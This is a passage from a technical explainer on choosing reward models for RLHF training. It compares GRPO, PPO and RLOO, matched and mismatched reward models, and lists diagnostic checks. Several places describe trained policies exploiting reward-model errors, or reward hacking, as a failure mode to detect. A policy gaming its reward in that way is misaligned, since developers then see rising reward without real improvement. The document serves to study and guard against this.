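They repeated the runs on the three 1B policies with GRPO, apparently with only two responses per prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so in a group of two, a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 1. On Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the policy with the lowest reward variance, true quality rose 28% to 43% more than under RLOO. On Pythia 1B it rose 26% to 55% less, although the reward models' own scores rose almost as much as under RLOO. These results suggest that dividing by the standard deviation can either help with a weak signal or amplify a reward model's errors, but three policies are too few to say when each happens.

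In the GRPO runs, the Gemma-based GRM reward model raised the quality of the two Llama policies by 0.290 and 0.150, and the Llama-based one raised it by 0.281 and 0.159. The differences between the two reward models are no larger than the variation between runs. On Pythia, which is related to neither, the Gemma-based one raised quality by 0.131 and the Llama-based one by 0.067. These results show no sign that a reward model from a different family than the policy does worse under GRPO, though the two reward models also differ in size.

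PPO could be more vulnerable to low reward variance than RLOO or GRPO. P's scores differ from their average of 0.55 by only 0.05. If PPO's critic predicts 0.25 instead of 0.55, both responses score well above its prediction, and the update makes both more probable. These errors can cancel out over many samples, but they make each batch noisier. RLOO and GRPO avoid this problem by comparing responses to the same prompt with each other.

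*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes a different correction, which adjusts the rewards in a group to increase their variance while keeping the expected reward the same.

For example, P's scores of 0.6 and 0.5 could become 0.9 and 0.2, which have the same average but 49 times the variance. The paper proves that the adjustment increases variance over all the policy's possible responses. However, if the ranking is wrong, a larger gap also magnifies the mistake.

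### Telling slow learning from over-optimisation

A reward model can give good best-of-n results and then poor PPO results for reasons other than low variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as the policy. Three of the reward models performed similarly in best-of-n, but the policies trained with two of them quickly got worse under PPO because they exploited errors in the reward model.

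Over-optimisation of this kind and slow learning from a weak signal should leave different traces in a training run:

| Measurement | Slow learning | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rises slowly and is still rising at the end | Keeps rising |
| Evaluation scores | Rise slowly along with the reward | Rise, then level off or fall |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | Stays small | Keeps growing |
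| Best checkpoint | Near the end | Well before the end |
| Effect of more training | Further improvement | No improvement, or a decline |

If the reward rises quickly but evaluation scores never improve, the reward model may be rewarding something that the evaluations don't measure, such as a particular style.

Reward models have different score ranges, so researchers should divide each run's rise in reward by the standard deviation of scores within prompts at the start of training before comparing runs.

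Malik and colleagues report no training curves, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Even the step number of each best checkpoint would help. Slow learning would be more likely if the best checkpoints for the Llama-based reward models came at the end of training, and over-optimisation would be more likely if they came early.

A longer version of run 15 would be a more direct test. The original learning rate fell linearly, which slows any policy's learning towards the end, so the researchers would need to stretch the schedule over the longer run instead of adding steps at the end. If the policy kept improving towards the 59.5 that run 4 reached, the Llama-based reward model's signal would have been useful but weak.

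## How should a developer choose a reward model for RL training?

For best-of-n, a developer can use the highest-scoring reward model on a leaderboard. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend using the top model's data and training settings to train a new reward model from a checkpoint in the policy's own post-training line. They give this advice for policy-gradient algorithms in general, although they tested only PPO.

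Lambert, a co-author, made the same distinction to VentureBeat. He said that "reward models need on-policy training recipes", meaning that the reward model should mirror the model it will train. For best-of-n or data filtering, he said, developers can choose a reward model by its benchmark score.

### What a developer gives up by retraining

If a developer with a Tulu policy follows the advice and uses a Tulu-based reward model, the best benchmark score available among reward models trained on the combined data drops from 72.8 to 68.2. But in the PPO runs closest to this case, the policy trained with the Tulu-based reward model scored 4.6 to 5.9 points higher.

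These results support starting the reward model from one's own checkpoint more strongly than they support copying the top recipe. Malik and colleagues tried each data mix on five starting checkpoints with about 8 billion parameters, and the recipe's combined data beat the better single mix on the benchmark for all five, by 1.5 to 8.8 points. After PPO, though, the matched reward models trained on the combined data did no better than those trained on Tulu data alone.

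A recipe can also include unsuitable data, as with the Skywork-only reward models, so the developer should check that the preference data cover the kinds of prompts used in RL.

The reward model's training settings also need some retuning. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a second pass through the Tulu data raised a Tulu-based reward model's benchmark score from 60.0 to 63.5, but a Qwen-based model's score only from 63.4 to 63.7. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the second pass lowered the Tulu-based model's score from 55.6 to 52.9.

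*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) notes that developers usually build the reward model from the policy's SFT checkpoint. A later checkpoint of the same model should also work, since reward models built on Tulu 3 RL trained the SFT policy almost as well as those built on the SFT checkpoint.

### The case for the strongest base model

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They recommend that developers search widely for a good base model. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on the first RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. The researchers trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on the small HelpSteer2 dataset, tuning the learning rate separately for each.

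Within each size group, the best base model scored 3% to 14% higher than the Llama 3 model. These gains are relative, so 14% on a score of 75 would be 10.5 points. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat Llama models of similar size.

Ahrabian and colleagues did not train any policies. They measured gains in accuracy on the first RewardBench, where Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models scored highest. The study can therefore help a developer find a good reward model for best-of-n, but it doesn't show that the same model would work well in RL.

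Even the benchmark advantage of a particular checkpoint may not last when the data and the test change. Both projects built reward models on the same five relatives of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Reward model starts from | Ahrabian and colleagues: HelpSteer2 data, first RewardBench | Malik and colleagues: combined data, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |
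| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 80.2 | 68.7 |

Only the models' rankings can be compared between columns. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores clearly higher than Tulu 3 8B SFT in the second column and slightly lower in the first. With HelpSteer2 data and the older benchmark, a developer with a Tulu policy would have had no reason to prefer the mismatched Llama checkpoint.

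A stronger argument for looking beyond the policy's own checkpoint is that a reward model can be larger than the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge picked one, and the policy learned from the pair through DPO. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge rated the results. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning kept improving as they grew beyond the policy's size.

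Accuracy was again an unreliable basis for choosing a judge. Judges that reasoned before judging were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered directly produced a policy with a higher peak rating. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge also differed in training method, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Every model was a Qwen3 model, so the study can't show whether the benefit of a larger judge from another family would outweigh the mismatch.

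### What recent open projects do

Several recent projects have used reward models from a different family than the policy. They don't appear to have compared these with matched ones.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) post-trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. In the last stage, they trained the policy with GRPO, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork's second reward-model series. They chose an open reward model so that others could reproduce the work. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks they monitored moved by at most 1.3 points.

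In this practical example, GRPO worked with a mismatched reward model at a much larger scale than in the experiments by Shang and colleagues. It didn't include a comparison with a matched reward model, so it is unclear whether the policy would have improved more with one.

NVIDIA uses a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before scoring and comparing two responses. The policies in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) use NVIDIA's own hybrid architecture, but their reward models are built on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a large reasoning model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same approach. *Nemotron 3 Nano* argues that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and make reward hacking less likely. This supports using a generative format but doesn't explain the choice of a Qwen model.

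Ai2, where Malik and colleagues did their work, has moved towards rewards that don't need a conventional reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes RL with automatic checks for some tasks and a language-model judge for others. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter model needed no reward model for RL on checkable tasks because the team had switched to GRPO, which has no critic to initialise from a reward model.

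Skywork's second series of reward models includes both Llama and Qwen versions, so a developer can often find one that shares the policy's pretrained base. However, a shared base was not enough to ensure good training results in RewardBench 2.

### Checks that cost less than a full run

A developer who can't easily train a matched reward model, or who wants to know whether a mismatched one is good enough, can run several cheaper checks first:

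| Check | Problem it can reveal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same responses in the benchmark code and the RL program | Wrong tokens or chat template | Follows from how the software works |
| Measure score spread and accuracy on the policy's own responses | Weak or inaccurate training signal | Published experiments, but no agreed threshold |
| Run a short pilot against a matched reward model | Little or no improvement | Follows from the mechanisms; published rankings have reversed later in training |
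| Track KL divergence in the pilot | Drift, or a policy that barely moves | Published for over-optimisation, untested for mismatch |
| Evaluate the policy without the reward model | Reward that rises while quality doesn't | Published experiments |

To check the chat template, the developer can score a hundred responses twice, once with the code that produced the benchmark result and once inside the RL program. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, the two programs are giving the reward model different text. Decoding the tokens that reach the reward model should reveal the cause, such as a missing end-of-turn marker. Both programs could share the same mistake, so the developer should also confirm that the benchmark code reproduces the reward model's published score.

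Chang and colleagues say that handling chat templates consistently was one of the details that made their training work. They base this on engineering experience with the policy's conversations, and nobody appears to have measured how much a wrong template harms a reward model in RL.

**Spread and accuracy.** Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, which is a reasonable sample size here as well. The prompts should come from the RL training set and include some with checkable answers. If 6 of the 16 responses to a prompt are correct, pairing each of them with each of the 10 incorrect ones gives 60 pairs. A reward model that scores the correct response higher in 48 of those pairs has 80% accuracy on that prompt.

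The same scores show how strong the signal is. The developer should look at the share of their total variance that lies within prompts and, when setting β, at their raw spread within each prompt. Razin and colleagues' results showed that accuracy matters as well as spread.

For testing a reward model, responses from a preference dataset are a poor substitute for the policy's own. Chang and colleagues used a reward model to score the chosen and rejected responses in three public datasets before training. The average gap between chosen and rejected scores was largest on HelpSteer3, at 6.65 points, compared with 4.98 and 4.18 on the other two. But when they trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. They concluded that the reward model couldn't reliably score responses to these more complex prompts.

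With GRPO, the developer should also count the groups whose scores are all nearly equal. *Olmo 3* removed groups with identical rewards, but a reward model with continuous scores rarely gives exact ties. Groups with nearly equal scores would pass this filter, and GRPO would still divide by their small standard deviation.

Chang and colleagues tested this division in an earlier stage, where a language model judged the results of web searches. Over the course of training, the policy scored 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions without the division and 49.7 to 58.7 with it. A pilot without the division is worth trying if the scores within many groups are nearly equal.

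In a short pilot, the developer trains two copies of the policy, one with the candidate reward model and one with a matched reward model trained on the same preference data, and keeps everything else the same. A full PPO run in RewardBench 2 took 768 GPU-hours. If that run had about as many steps as Lambert and colleagues planned for their PPO run, a 200-step pilot would take about 115 GPU-hours. The pilot should follow the full run's learning-rate schedule and stop early, because a compressed schedule would change how fast the policy learns.

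Nobody knows how early the gap in RewardBench 2 appeared, and a difference of about a point in a pilot could easily be chance.

Rankings can also change later, as they did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues compared a trained reasoning judge with its untrained version. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the untrained judge was rated 542. A pilot that ended near the peak would have missed the decline. A pilot is therefore more useful for ruling out a reward model that hardly improves the policy than for choosing between two that work. In the full run, the developer can limit the damage from a late decline by evaluating checkpoints regularly, as the *Tulu 3* team did every 40 to 100 steps.

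*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a setup in which the reward model is trained on pairs of responses from the SFT model, and a KL penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those. KL divergence then roughly measures how far the policy has moved from the responses the reward model was trained to judge. A public reward model has usually been trained on other models' responses, so a low KL divergence is weaker evidence that it can judge the policy's responses well.

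Comparing the two pilots at equal KL divergence as well as at equal steps can help locate the problem. If the candidate's policy has barely moved from its starting point, the reward signal may be too weak or β too high. If it has moved as far as the other policy but improved less, the reward model is probably rewarding changes that don't help. This interpretation follows from the proposed mechanisms, but no published experiment has tested it on a mismatched reward model.

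**Independent evaluation.** During training, Chang and colleagues also tracked the reward on Arena-Hard prompts that the policy didn't train on. The same Skywork reward model scored the responses, so this check could show whether the gains carried over to new prompts but not whether the reward model was wrong. They used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, for the final win rates.

A developer may need more than one outside evaluation to choose a reward model, because training can raise a policy's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. When Dou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the matched Skywork reward model, the policy's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 23.7 to 50.0, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 42.3 to 39.8. Training with the Gemma-based reward model gave similar results, with scores of 50.6 on AlpacaEval and 39.2 on Arena-Hard.
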